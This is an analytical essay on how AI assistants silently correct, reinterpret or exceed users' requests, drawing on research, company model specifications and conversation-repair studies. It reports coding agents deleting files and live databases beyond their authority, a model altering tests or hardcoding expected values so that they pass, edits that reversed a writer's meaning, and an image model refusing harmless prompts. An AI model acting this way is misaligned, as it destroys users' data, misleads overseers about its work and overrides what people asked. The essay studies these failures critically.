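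Users can often see this kind of change if the assistant explains itself. Anyone who reads that the cowboy's horse is called Sunday will know something has gone wrong. A wrong but plausible diagnosis is harder to catch, because a doctor would have to go back to the details the model discounted.

### Instructions that go against a habit

A puzzle can mislead a model by resembling another puzzle, but models also depart from plain instructions that ask for something unusual. For *Inverse IFEval* (2025), researchers identified what annotators normally treat as a good answer when they prepare training data, then wrote 1,012 questions in Chinese and English that called for something else, such as text with deliberate flaws, wrong answers, or advice with no bullet points or paragraph breaks. The researchers don't claim that all these requests are useful in practice, but similar ones can be. A teacher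 may want a paragraph full of spelling mistakes for pupils to correct, or three wrong answers for a multiple-choice quiz.

On the English questions about deliberate flaws, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, both with extended reasoning, scored about 84 per cent, while GPT-4.1 scored 45 per cent. With unconventional formatting, GPT-5 scored 73 per cent and Claude Opus 4 scored 47 per cent. Claude Opus 4 gave wrong answers 90 per cent of the time when users wanted them, and DeepSeek-V3.1 never did.

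A model that tidies the teacher's paragraph does what Colin's assistant did with "Cathrine", except that this time the writer wanted the mistakes. Charity can't explain the change, because the request says explicitly that the flaws are intentional. The researchers attribute it to "cognitive inertia", meaning that models have learned from examples in which good answers are always correct and neatly laid out. If so, the developers contributed to the behaviour without adopting a policy, because they trained the model to give most people what they want, and it did the same for someone who had asked for something else.

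Long reasoning helped on the English questions, where the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length scored 54 per cent and the version that doesn't scored 40. On Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles, the same family of models fell from 74 per cent to 38 when it reasoned at length. Extra reasoning may help a model keep track of an unusual instruction but also give it more chances to revert to a famous solution. That would explain both results, but neither study tested it.

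By 2026 researchers were testing the same thing in coding agents, assistants that edit files and run programs on a user's computer. An agent may follow a rule only because it would have behaved that way anyway. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) therefore ran some tasks without the rules to see what agents did by default, and used their own judgment to classify the rules these runs didn't cover. They then compared 12 models on 60 coding tasks, each with several rounds of instructions.

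All 12 models scored lower on rules that went against the default than they did overall, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9 per cent of all rules and 78.6 per cent of those that went against the default. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83.1 and 77.0 per cent. The gap between rules that went against the default and the remaining rules is wider than these figures show, because the overall score includes both kinds, and rules against the default made up about half of the total. If that share was the same for Opus 4.7, it must have followed about 94 per cent of the remaining rules. Another model, GPT-5.2, contributed to most of the verdicts, so the exact figures depend partly on its judgment.

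Coding agents in real projects also follow instructions unevenly. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared software projects' written instructions for agents with the code the agents then produced. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some rules consistently and others essentially never. A rule that an agent never follows is easier to notice than one it breaks now and then, but only if somebody checks, and a user who wrote down twenty rules to avoid having to think about them may not check.

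### Edits that shift a writer's meaning

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects chosen to bring out their cultural practices and values. One group wrote without AI, and the other saw AI suggestions in the text as they typed. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. The Americans also gained more productivity, since the Indian participants had to put in more effort to get a similar benefit.

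These writers saw each suggestion and could ignore it. But someone who accepts a phrase here and there doesn't see how far the whole essay has moved from what she would have written alone. Beverley's adviser had a similar effect with the ready-made plan. The suggestions were likely continuations, not interpretations of a finished sentence, and what counted as likely reflected other people's writing more than the writer's own.

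An editing request should be safer, because the writer has already said what she thinks. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after getting comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only the grammar.

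One student wrote that since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently enough to enjoy their advantages. The edit reversed the student's reason and removed "perhaps". A charitable reader would not have made this change, because the original sentence was clear and its reasoning held together. The new version gives a reason for adopting self-driving cars but concludes that the country should wait.

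In another essay, the student gave the arguments on both sides before concluding in favour of the cars. GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision, removed most of the case against them and kept the conclusion. This is more like strong charity, since the writer ends up with a more confident argument, but readers also lose objections that the student thought they should hear.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes across all the essays by turning each draft into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The students' revisions moved their essays a little, in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. Under that instruction, the models also cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent, which makes writing sound less personal.

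Two features of the design weaken the result about grammar. The expert sometimes asked for changes to the content, so a model told to fix only the grammar also saw requests to do more. And a distance between sets of numbers can reflect differences in vocabulary and tone as well as in what an essay claims. Still, the students had the same comments and changed less, and the models changed emotional language more when they worked without the comments. The reversed conclusion is a mistake however the instructions are read.

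The same researchers asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini. About half of this group hardly used it to produce text, and their essays resembled those of people who had no assistant. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9 per cent higher than in the group without AI. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that these essays fail to convey what the writers think. That may be true, but people chose how much to use the model, and someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness has more reason to let it write the essay.

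The closest evidence in these studies of how people judge being rewritten is the heavy users' opinions of their essays. They found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI found theirs, yet they were about as satisfied with them. Perhaps they didn't care much about their voice in a paid task for strangers. Whatever the reason, a developer who measures only satisfaction won't find out that users think the writing sounds less like their own.

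Writers can spot edits like these by comparing the two versions line by line. But many people ask for a grammar check to avoid another close reading, and a sentence with "drawbacks" and "benefits" in the wrong places looks normal.

Models from three companies pushed the essays in the same direction, so something in how developers train them probably contributes. The developers did not set out to make students more enthusiastic about self-driving cars.

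### Image prompts rewritten by design

Developers of image generators, by contrast, have changed users' requests on purpose. In July 2022 OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL-E 2 would show a wider range of people when a prompt such as "firefighter" didn't mention race or gender. Some users then asked for a person holding a sign, without specifying the text, and received pictures of signs with words like "black" or "female" on them. They concluded that the system was adding words to their prompts.

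OpenAI was more open about DALL-E 3, which it added to ChatGPT in October 2023. A language model rewrote each request before passing it to the image model. In its system card, a document describing the model's behaviour and risks, OpenAI said that this made prompts more effective and helped enforce the company's guidelines. The rewriting removed the names of public figures, gave people specific attributes and described branded objects in general terms. Users could open an image to read the revised prompt, and software developers received it with the image. Developers couldn't switch the rewriting off, so OpenAI's documentation included wording they could add to ask for the prompt to be left unchanged.

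In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 received images of Black and Asian people in uniform. Requests for America's founding fathers produced similar results. Google then stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, said the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where it clearly should not. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

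Someone who asks for "a teacher" has left the teacher's appearance open, so the system has to choose one, and varying it overrides nothing the user said or meant. A request for German soldiers of 1943 leaves much less open, because any reader can infer roughly what the picture should look like from the date and the army. The Gemini images therefore resulted from both a policy and an error, since Google had decided to add variety but had not meant to add it to pictures of the Wehrmacht. Google's aim was also mainly to be fair to the groups that image generators tend to leave out, rather than to benefit the user, so the policy was mostly not paternalistic even when it was hidden. Removing a celebrity's name from a request likewise protects the celebrity.

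By 2025 rewriting was an ordinary feature, and the companies now described it mainly as a way to get better pictures. OpenAI told developers in its guide that its language models would automatically revise a prompt before generating an image, and that the software would return the revised text. Google documented a prompt rewriter for its Imagen models that was on by default but could be turned off by developers. Google presented it as a way to reflect the intention behind the original prompt more closely, which is much the same reason Scriven gave for reinterpreting a clumsy argument.

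Adding detail to a prompt like "dog on beach" is probably welcome, since few people who type three words have decided on the light and camera angle. A photographer who wants a plain picture to compare with others has reason to object. She can do so easily if she is a programmer with access to the revised prompt, but someone using an app built by another company sees only what that company chooses to show.

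### Coding agents that do more than they were asked

An agent can do what a user asked and then do more. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who casually asks an agent to tidy a folder. The folder contains two rubbish files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted everything when running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

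The researchers built 500 such scenarios, all with harmless requests that an agent could complete without exceeding its authority. They counted a run as "overeager" if the agent changed something or read sensitive information without the user's explicit or implied authorisation. Their roughly 7,500 runs covered Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenHands. The table gives the percentage of overeager runs for the three models they tried in all four products.

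| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

Sonnet 4.6 went too far about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. How often a model goes too far therefore depends heavily on how a company designs the product around it. Developers choose whether to let an agent continue without asking, even though nobody had a policy of deleting the passwords. These figures describe agents running without the permission checks that a user could switch on. They may also be somewhat too high, because when a person reviewed 50 of the runs, about a quarter of those that the automatic rules had flagged were acceptable, all of them in one type of scenario.

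Qu and colleagues also tested the effect of stating in the prompt exactly what the agent may touch. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 3.9 per cent of the time with this statement and 15.8 per cent without it. With GLM-4.6 the difference was 17.1 percentage points, but it shrank to 2.6 in the larger and more varied set. So the agents overstepped less often when the user spelled out a limit than when they had to infer one. A charitable reader of "tidy this up" would infer the limit quite easily, because hardly anyone who asks for a tidy folder wants to lose the passwords to a working system.

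Qu and colleagues cite two incidents outside the laboratory. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted more than 1,200 records from a live database, although the user, Jason Lemkin, said he had told it to make no changes. In 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running a Claude Opus model, deleted PocketOS's main database and the backup stored with it, reportedly in nine seconds. The owners of the data could see these changes only after they were made.

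*SNARE* (2026) extended this work to 10,000 runs with four agents and five models. Its scenarios adapt to each agent to bring out overeager behaviour, so it is better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often ordinary users encounter them.

Farid's complaint was different because his assistant replaced the method he had asked for and changed nothing else. The closest evidence comes from studies of program repair. In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), 11.86 per cent of the classified failures were "over-repair", in which a model rewrites correct code when a small change would do. In one case, a program that decodes messages needed one extra check before reading a particular value. The model added six checks, three of them unnecessary. One made the program misread certain incomplete messages and record a wrong position. The tests still passed because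 none covered incomplete messages.

Over-repair looks like the charity a conscientious programmer shows a colleague who has asked for too little, but in this case it made the program worse. Programmers can normally see such changes because their tools display every line an agent has added or removed. But six prudent-looking checks are harder to review than one, and a programmer who sees that the tests pass may not read the checks closely.

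Agents sometimes do less than a user wants while appearing to do what he asked. Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that the model sometimes got tests to pass by making the program return the expected values or by altering the tests. If Farid's assistant had done this, his test would have passed, but his software would have been no more reliable. This would not have improved on his request, because it would have defeated the purpose of the test.

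### Phrases offered to people who speak through a device

Some people who can't rely on speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), typing or selecting words on a device that says them aloud. Typing is much slower than talking, so designers have long used language models to save effort. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) describes systems that complete words, predict the next word, retrieve stored phrases and expand abbreviations. One of these systems lets people type only the first letter of each word.

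Suppose a woman using such a system types "c y p t b o". She could mean "Can you put the blanket on?" or "Can you pass the butter over?" The device has to guess, and a good guess gives her a whole sentence for six keystrokes. Charitable interpretation is useful here because it helps her say what she already means, and if the device shows her the options before it speaks, she can choose the one she meant. But according to one study that the paper reports, word predictions can speed people up or slow them down, depending on when they appear and how the person types.

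*I, Robot?* (2025), in which researchers reflect on their own use of a personalised AI speech device, notes that ordinary AI suggestions rarely capture the nuance of someone's identity, so people spend a lot of effort editing them. This is a nuisance for someone writing an occasional email, but a heavy burden for someone who relies on a speech device for everyday conversation.

*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) reports that AAC users and the professionals who work with them worry that AI will make everyone's messages sound alike and blur the line between the user's own voice and what the system has generated. But users also have to keep up with the conversation, and a joke is little use once the subject has changed. The paper describes earlier research that found people would accept less control over their words to make a humorous comment sooner.

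A user who picks a device's ready-made joke because her own would take too long has still seen the words and chosen them. Her choice is evidence that the phrase was good enough for the moment, but weaker evidence that it was what she meant. She can say afterwards that it wasn't quite what she had in mind without contradicting herself.

Her listeners know even less, because they hear one voice and can't tell which words she typed and which the device supplied. They may hold her to a phrasing she would never have chosen, or credit the machine with a remark that was entirely hers. The second mistake may hurt more, because it denies credit to a person who has worked hard to say something in her own words.

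Training a model on one person's conversations should reduce the need for editing. *I, Robot?* warns that such a model can exaggerate some parts of a person's identity, and that its suggestions may bring up private matters at the wrong moment.

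## Correcting openly, asking, or doing as told

A speech device that shows its guesses before speaking lets the user reject them. Other assistants can do this too when they doubt a request. Suppose Nadia, who works for a charity, attaches a file to a message and writes, "Summarise the March report for me." The attached file is the May report, but there is also a March report in a folder the assistant can open. It could respond in four ways:

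- Do as told, and summarise the March report from the folder.
- Correct the request silently, and summarise the May report under the heading "Summary".
- Correct it with notice, by summarising the May report and adding, "This is the May report, which is the one you attached."
- Ask, "Do you mean the May report you attached?"

Nadia probably meant the report she attached, though she may have attached the wrong file. Doing as told ignores good evidence of what she meant, even though taking her at her word seems respectful. If the brother at breakfast had put the milk in the oven because his sister told him to, she would have thought he was mocking her.

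Asking Nadia and notifying her both let her see the correction, but the assistant notifies her only after it has acted. This hardly matters with a summary, since she can ask for another. If she had wanted the report emailed to the trustees, they would already have the wrong report by the time she saw the notice.

### How people repair misunderstandings

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), used recordings of everyday American talk to study what people do when they have trouble speaking, hearing or understanding. They found that people correct themselves far more often than others correct them, partly because speakers get the first chance and usually fix a problem within the same sentence or just after it. Listeners rarely interrupt to correct a speaker, and often wait slightly longer than usual before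 replying, which gives the speaker another chance.

Even when listeners know the right word, they often only point to the problem. In one recording, a man says that someone else likes "that waiter over there". His friend repeats "Wait-er?", and the man says, "Waitress, sorry." In another, a boy counting to ten in a game of tag says "eleven" instead of "seven". Two other children let him finish, then question the "eleven" without saying "seven", and he gets it right only after both have asked.

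Listeners who do suggest a word usually phrase it as a question. When a woman says that single beds are awfully thin to sleep on, her friend asks, "Y'mean narrow?", and she agrees that they're awfully narrow. Another woman hints at a "physical answer" to her trouble in the bathroom. Her friend suggests that she means taking a laxative at night, and she replies, "No, suppositories." Schegloff and colleagues describe the listener as offering the correction for the speaker to accept or reject, rather than asserting it.

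Asking "Do you mean X?" leaves the decision with the speaker. She knows what the listener suspects, and nothing happens until she answers. If she says yes, she takes responsibility for the new wording. Even if she says yes only because she likes the suggestion, she knows it came from the listener.

People don't ask about everything, though. Schegloff and colleagues point out that a listener who understands a remark well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to reply, and usually just replies. In one of their recordings, a saleswoman calls a single perfume "the newest fragrances", and her customer says "Uh huh". Silent correction like this is common in ordinary conversation, and people generally don't mind it.

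But a reply usually shows how the listener took the remark, which gives the speaker another chance to correct a misunderstanding. In one recording, Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open, and Zebrach starts pointing some out. Annie explains that she means the roads, not the shelters. Zebrach's answer had revealed the interpretation without stating it. A summary headed "May report" would likewise show Nadia how the assistant took her request, whereas one headed "Summary" might not. Tessa would have no chance to correct the assistant if it sent her softened cover letter straight to the employer.

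Outright correction seems less rare when adults talk to children. Schegloff and colleagues suggest it may be a way of dealing with people who are still learning to monitor and correct themselves, though they had only limited data on this. If they are right, that could explain why an adult might feel talked down to when someone simply replaces her word. But their findings don't show that listeners hold back out of respect. They use "preference" as a technical term for how conversation is organised, and explicitly not for anyone's motives.

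Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, measured how often listeners ask. They recorded relaxed conversations between family and friends in 12 languages, including Dutch, Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled a problem 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

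Listeners in all 12 languages used the same three kinds of question. They could signal a problem without locating it ("Huh?"), ask about one part of the remark ("Who?"), or offer an interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). People generally chose the most specific question they could. They said the equivalent of "Huh?" mainly when they had little choice, for example when it was noisy or they were busy with something else. If the first question didn't solve the problem, the next was usually more specific.

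A specific question takes more effort from the listener but saves the speaker some. "Huh?" usually makes the speaker repeat everything, whereas "She had a boy?" needs only a yes. Dingemanse and colleagues found that, on average, the question and answer together were about as long as the remark that caused the trouble. They see a kind of altruism in asking specific questions, because a selfish listener could always say "Huh?" and leave the work to the speaker. An assistant that responds to Nadia with "Could you clarify your request?" acts much like that selfish listener, because it can see both file names and could name the likely one.

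The figure of 1.4 minutes isn't a target for assistants. Many of these questions arose because people hadn't heard each other, which doesn't happen with typed requests. And friends at a table can answer in a second, while someone who has left an agent working on a task may not see its question until the next day.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how they want their models to handle requests. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company said that models need to go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive, and should understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec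 Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), compares the new text with the old and quotes at length a passage about paternalism. OpenAI wrote that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people where they most need help, in cases they did not fully anticipate. But it also wrote that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". This second point is very close to Shiffrin's account of paternalism, and the word "privately" makes it a good description of silent correction.

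OpenAI asks the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think again. Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model can mention the possible regret, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made. Under this rule, an assistant could warn Tessa about the word "fired" but not replace it, even if it correctly predicted that she would agree to "left".

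According to Mowshowitz, the new text also requires the model to follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions, and to cover several readings at once if it can. Nadia's assistant could therefore summarise both reports. Covering both readings is fine for a page of text, but not for train tickets. The model should also check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed.

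Newsroom America also reports a new subsection on how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. As Mowshowitz summarises this guidance, context should not override the details of a request, and the model should use it silently or naturally where possible. An assistant can use context such as Catherine Doyle's signature without comment. Silent use is riskier when the context only suggests what someone usually wants. If Nadia has asked for the latest report every month, that is some evidence that she meant May, but she can't correct the assistant's guess if she doesn't know it made one.

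The other change is that OpenAI moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the level that only the company can set to one that users can explicitly override. Someone who doesn't want to hear about every small change can now say so, which seems right if the point of telling users is to leave decisions with them. But a side effect, such as the loss of a file, happens in addition to the task, so the principle applies less clearly to an assistant that has reinterpreted the task without saying so.

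These ideas predate 2026. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI wanted models to clarify assumptions and uncertain details without "steering users with an agenda". Its *Model Spec* (2025) listed misunderstanding the task as a risk, and gave the example of an assistant that deletes every file when someone says "clean up my desktop". According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises, like the one in Joan's request for a ticket on 31 April.

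In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for a similar balance. Claude should interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. It should also respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and care about their well-being, including in the long term. When a course of action seems mistaken, Claude should say so but respect the person's final decision.

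The constitution is stricter about substitutes. If Claude won't do everything someone asks, it may help with part of the task or suggest a safer way to reach the same goal. But it should not do something else instead unless the person explicitly asks for that, and it should not deliver a weaker result while pretending otherwise. These rules appear in a discussion of refusals, and Farid's assistant wasn't refusing anything when it rewrote his code. However, the constitution also tells Claude to stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do, which would probably cover his case.

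Anthropic recognises that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time when Claude is doing a long task alone. Claude should look for ways to avoid this, such as making its choices clear and easy to reverse and continuing to work while a question is open. It should be most willing to pause just before a potentially destructive action. For such tasks, then, Anthropic recommends correcting openly at most doubtful steps and asking before the dangerous ones.

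Both companies reject purely literal obedience, and neither wants a model to substitute its own idea of what would be best. OpenAI is more explicit about paternalism. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and not one that its models should pursue autonomously. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgment by asking it to weigh people's long-term well-being against their autonomy, but forbids it to act on that judgment by doing something other than what was asked.

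That rule works only if Claude already knows what the person asked for. Summarising the May report gives Nadia what she asked for, in the sense that matters to her, if "the March report" was a slip, but it is a substitute if she meant March. The companies' general advice doesn't cover how confident a model must be before it treats a word as a slip, or when a doubt is serious enough to justify a question. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in OpenAI's document have overdetermined answers, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases.

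These documents also describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. In Huang and colleagues' coding tests, Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after the constitution, broke more than a fifth of the rules that went against its habits.

### More literal models

AI developers can reduce silent correction by training models to take instructions more literally. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1, a model it released in April 2025, said that the model followed instructions "more closely and more literally" than earlier models, which tended to infer intent more liberally. Software developers might therefore have to rewrite prompts that relied on the older models to fill in missing details.

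Anthropic gave similar advice about the Claude 4 models, which it released a month later. It said that customers who liked earlier models doing more than asked might now have to request this. It later added an example in which someone writes, "Can you suggest some changes?" Claude may respond with suggestions without editing the file, even if the person wanted it to make the changes.

Suggesting changes when the user wanted edits is probably a better mistake than the reverse. A person who wanted Claude to edit the file can say "go ahead", but one who wanted only suggestions would have to find and undo the edits. However, literal reading makes things harder for people who speak indirectly. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, though it is literally a question about ability, and a user who has learned to phrase requests this way to be polite may have to stop doing so to get anything done.

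The same guides give developers ready-made wording to make a model more or less likely to act without clear instructions. Anthropic's includes one instruction telling Claude to infer the most useful likely action and take it when the user's intent is unclear, and another telling it to make no changes until the user clearly asks for them. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5 tells agents that should work without interruption to act on the most reasonable assumption and record it for the user to read afterwards, rather than ask people to confirm it.

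OpenAI's instruction in effect tells the model to correct a request and disclose the correction. If a developer left out the part about recording assumptions, the instruction would be to correct silently, and users would have no way of knowing. Many people use a model through another company's product, so how it treats their doubtful requests may depend on a few lines of instructions they never see, much as a hidden prompt rewriter can determine what pictures they get.

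### How often models ask and whether it helps

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models establish that they have understood each other. It used records of conversations with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and conversations in which people played both the customer and the assistant. The models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification, and sixteen times less likely to follow up by requesting more information. Problems early in a conversation predicted breakdowns later.

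The human conversations used for comparison were largely about arranging things like hotels and taxis, where an assistant has to know the date and the number of guests. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a poem may be happy with whatever it writes, so the difference may partly reflect the subject of the conversations. But the researchers also built a test from real requests where models had failed to establish what the user wanted, and leading models did poorly on it.

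In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model doesn't wait for the information it needs. They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when the models received the full instruction at the start.

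The models did almost as well as before when they got all the pieces in a single message, so the pieces themselves didn't cause the problem. In conversation, they tended to guess the missing details, offer a complete answer too early, and then rely on that answer even after new information had shown it to be wrong. This is a reason to doubt that users can easily correct an unstated assumption later. If Nadia's assistant starts from the wrong report, she may use her next three messages to improve a summary that she should have discarded.

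Laban and colleagues didn't test whether asking would have prevented this. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2025) came closer. It gave coding agents descriptions of real software faults with details removed, and a simulated user who had the full description could answer questions. Agents that asked recovered much of the performance they had lost, but the models were bad at telling which descriptions were incomplete. This difficulty in knowing when to ask is also Stevens's main reason for thinking that a rule about asking can't replace charity.

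Simulated users answer at once and never get tired of questions, so Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) also tested their system, *CollabLLM*, on 201 people who used an assistant to write a document. They had trained the model to choose replies based on their effect on the rest of the conversation, and it often asked about the user's aims before writing. People were 17.6 per cent more satisfied with it than with an ordinary version and spent 10.4 per cent less time. This suggests that well-chosen questions can save time overall, though the model had also learned other cooperative habits, which may explain part of the improvement.

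Recent agents ask more often than the chatbots in Shaikh and colleagues' records did. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that on the most complex tasks its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This doesn't show that it asked at the right moments. An agent could ask which of two sensible designs someone prefers and then, without asking, delete a folder it mistook for rubbish.

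### The expected cost of each response

Some invented numbers help show when each response makes sense. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that Nadia meant the May report. If the assistant summarises the wrong report without telling her which one it used, she will find out only after copying the figures into her slides, and will lose 20 minutes. If it does tell her, she will lose 3 minutes when it is wrong. If it asks first, she will spend 1 minute answering, whether or not its guess would have been right.

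Silent correction is wrong one time in ten, so it loses an average of 2 minutes (0.1 × 20). If the assistant gives notice of the correction, the average falls to 0.3 minutes (0.1 × 3). Asking always takes 1 minute. Doing as told is wrong nine times in ten, and loses an average of 2.7 minutes if the summary is clearly labelled as the March report and 18 if it isn't.

On these figures, correction with notice is the best of the four options. The table shows how the expected time lost, in minutes, changes when one of the assumptions changes.

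| What changes | Silent correction | Correction with notice | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| The corrected reading is only 60% likely | 8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| An announced mistake takes 15 minutes to fix | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Nadia reads only half of the notices | 2 | 1.15 | 1 |
| The question holds up her work for an hour | 2 | 0.3 | 60 |

Asking is better than giving notice when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the time lost to an announced mistake, is greater than the time the question takes. With the original times, the assistant should ask if there is more than a one in three chance that it is wrong. With the original 90 per cent chance of being right, it should ask if an announced mistake would take more than 10 minutes to fix. Sending the wrong report to the trustees or buying a ticket that Joan can't return would easily pass that mark.

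The row about unread notices matters because a notice is useful only to someone who sees it. In this example, if Nadia reads fewer than about 59 per cent of the notices, giving notice is worse than asking. An agent may finish a long task with a page of notes in which the one important assumption comes eleventh, so a developer who wants to rely on notices has to keep them short and put the doubtful ones first.

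Notices also take time to read, which the table leaves out. If each takes six seconds, or 0.1 minutes, silent correction takes less time on average when the chance of a mistake is below about 0.6 per cent, or one in 170. The chance of wrongly correcting "Cathrine" may well be lower than that, given all those signed messages. The calculation supports correcting obvious typing errors without comment, as most people would expect.

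### What the calculation leaves out

If the respect objection is right, silent correction can do harm that can't be measured in minutes. The calculation includes a loss only when Nadia's assistant guesses wrong. This seems fair, because if the guess is right, she meant the May report all along and has lost nothing. But suppose an assistant is 90 per cent sure that Tessa will be pleased with "left". It is predicting what she would like, not estimating what she meant. Even if the prediction is right, the assistant has decided for her how to describe her past, and the calculation still treats this as a complete success.

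A developer could include the loss by adding, say, five minutes to the time counted against every silent change that isn't a correction of a slip. This would make such changes less attractive, but it treats the loss as an inconvenience that enough saved time can outweigh. The returning officer who improves a voter's ballot paper isn't entitled to do so just because it spares her a long queue. Anyone who sees silent correction as similar will use the calculation only to choose among responses that leave the decision with the user.

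An average also hides who gets the wrong result. If a million people send requests like Nadia's and the assistant always assumes that they meant the attached file, about 100,000 of them will get the wrong summary. If the mistakes fall at random, each person loses a little time now and then. But an assistant that corrects requests towards what most people want will make most of its mistakes with people who want something unusual, and it may make them repeatedly. For a teacher who regularly needs text with spelling mistakes in it, the chance that the "corrected" reading is right is close to zero, not 90 per cent.

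Finally, the calculation depends on how the assistant arrived at its 90 per cent confidence. Jang and colleagues' models treated a deliberate "not" in a prompt as a typo, and a model 90 per cent confident in that correction would have calculated that it didn't need to ask. The calculation is most reliable when an assistant has evidence about the particular request, such as an attached file, and least reliable when its confidence comes only from finding the request strange.

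### When questions are a burden

People use assistants to save effort, and answering questions takes effort. This is the obvious objection to the idea that an assistant should show respect for its users by asking whenever it has any doubt. If Nadia sends forty requests a day and spends a minute answering a question about each, she loses forty minutes, mostly to confirming what the assistant had already guessed. She will probably start clicking "yes" without reading, and then the questions will protect her no better than notices she ignores. They may even harm her, because she will be on record as having approved a mistake she never noticed.

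Questions can also be condescending. Suppose Tessa writes that her last employer fired her and the assistant asks, "Do you mean that you left?" Her word was clear, so the assistant is using the question to tell her that she has said something unwise. Schegloff and colleagues note that people regularly use and understand such questions as a first sign of disagreement. Saying plainly that some employers react badly to "fired" would be more honest, and she could accept or ignore the point.

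The Model Spec's advice to check with people who might not endorse their request on reflection could lead to many questions of this kind, because almost anyone might reconsider almost any request. An adult who has to confirm that she really wants to send a blunt email, order a second dessert or delete her own photographs may reasonably feel that the assistant is supervising her. Mill's bystanders may stop the man once to tell him about the bridge, but it would be intrusive to stop him at every bridge in town.

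Clarifying questions may also burden some users more than others. An assistant that finds some people's English harder to predict will ask them more questions, even when they have said exactly what they mean. Each question may be polite and sensible, but these users will spend more time than others proving that they meant what they wrote. A developer could check for this by comparing how often the assistant questions different groups and how often their answers change its interpretation. If one group nearly always confirms its original words, the assistant is questioning that group too much.

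Users can settle part of this in advance. Nadia might tell the assistant to use the attached file whenever there is a conflict and to say so in the first line, but to ask before it sends anything to the trustees. She has then agreed to this kind of correction and knows what to look for. Few people will write such instructions on their first day, so developers still have to choose a default. The figures support correcting openly when the work is easy to redo, and asking a specific question first when it isn't.
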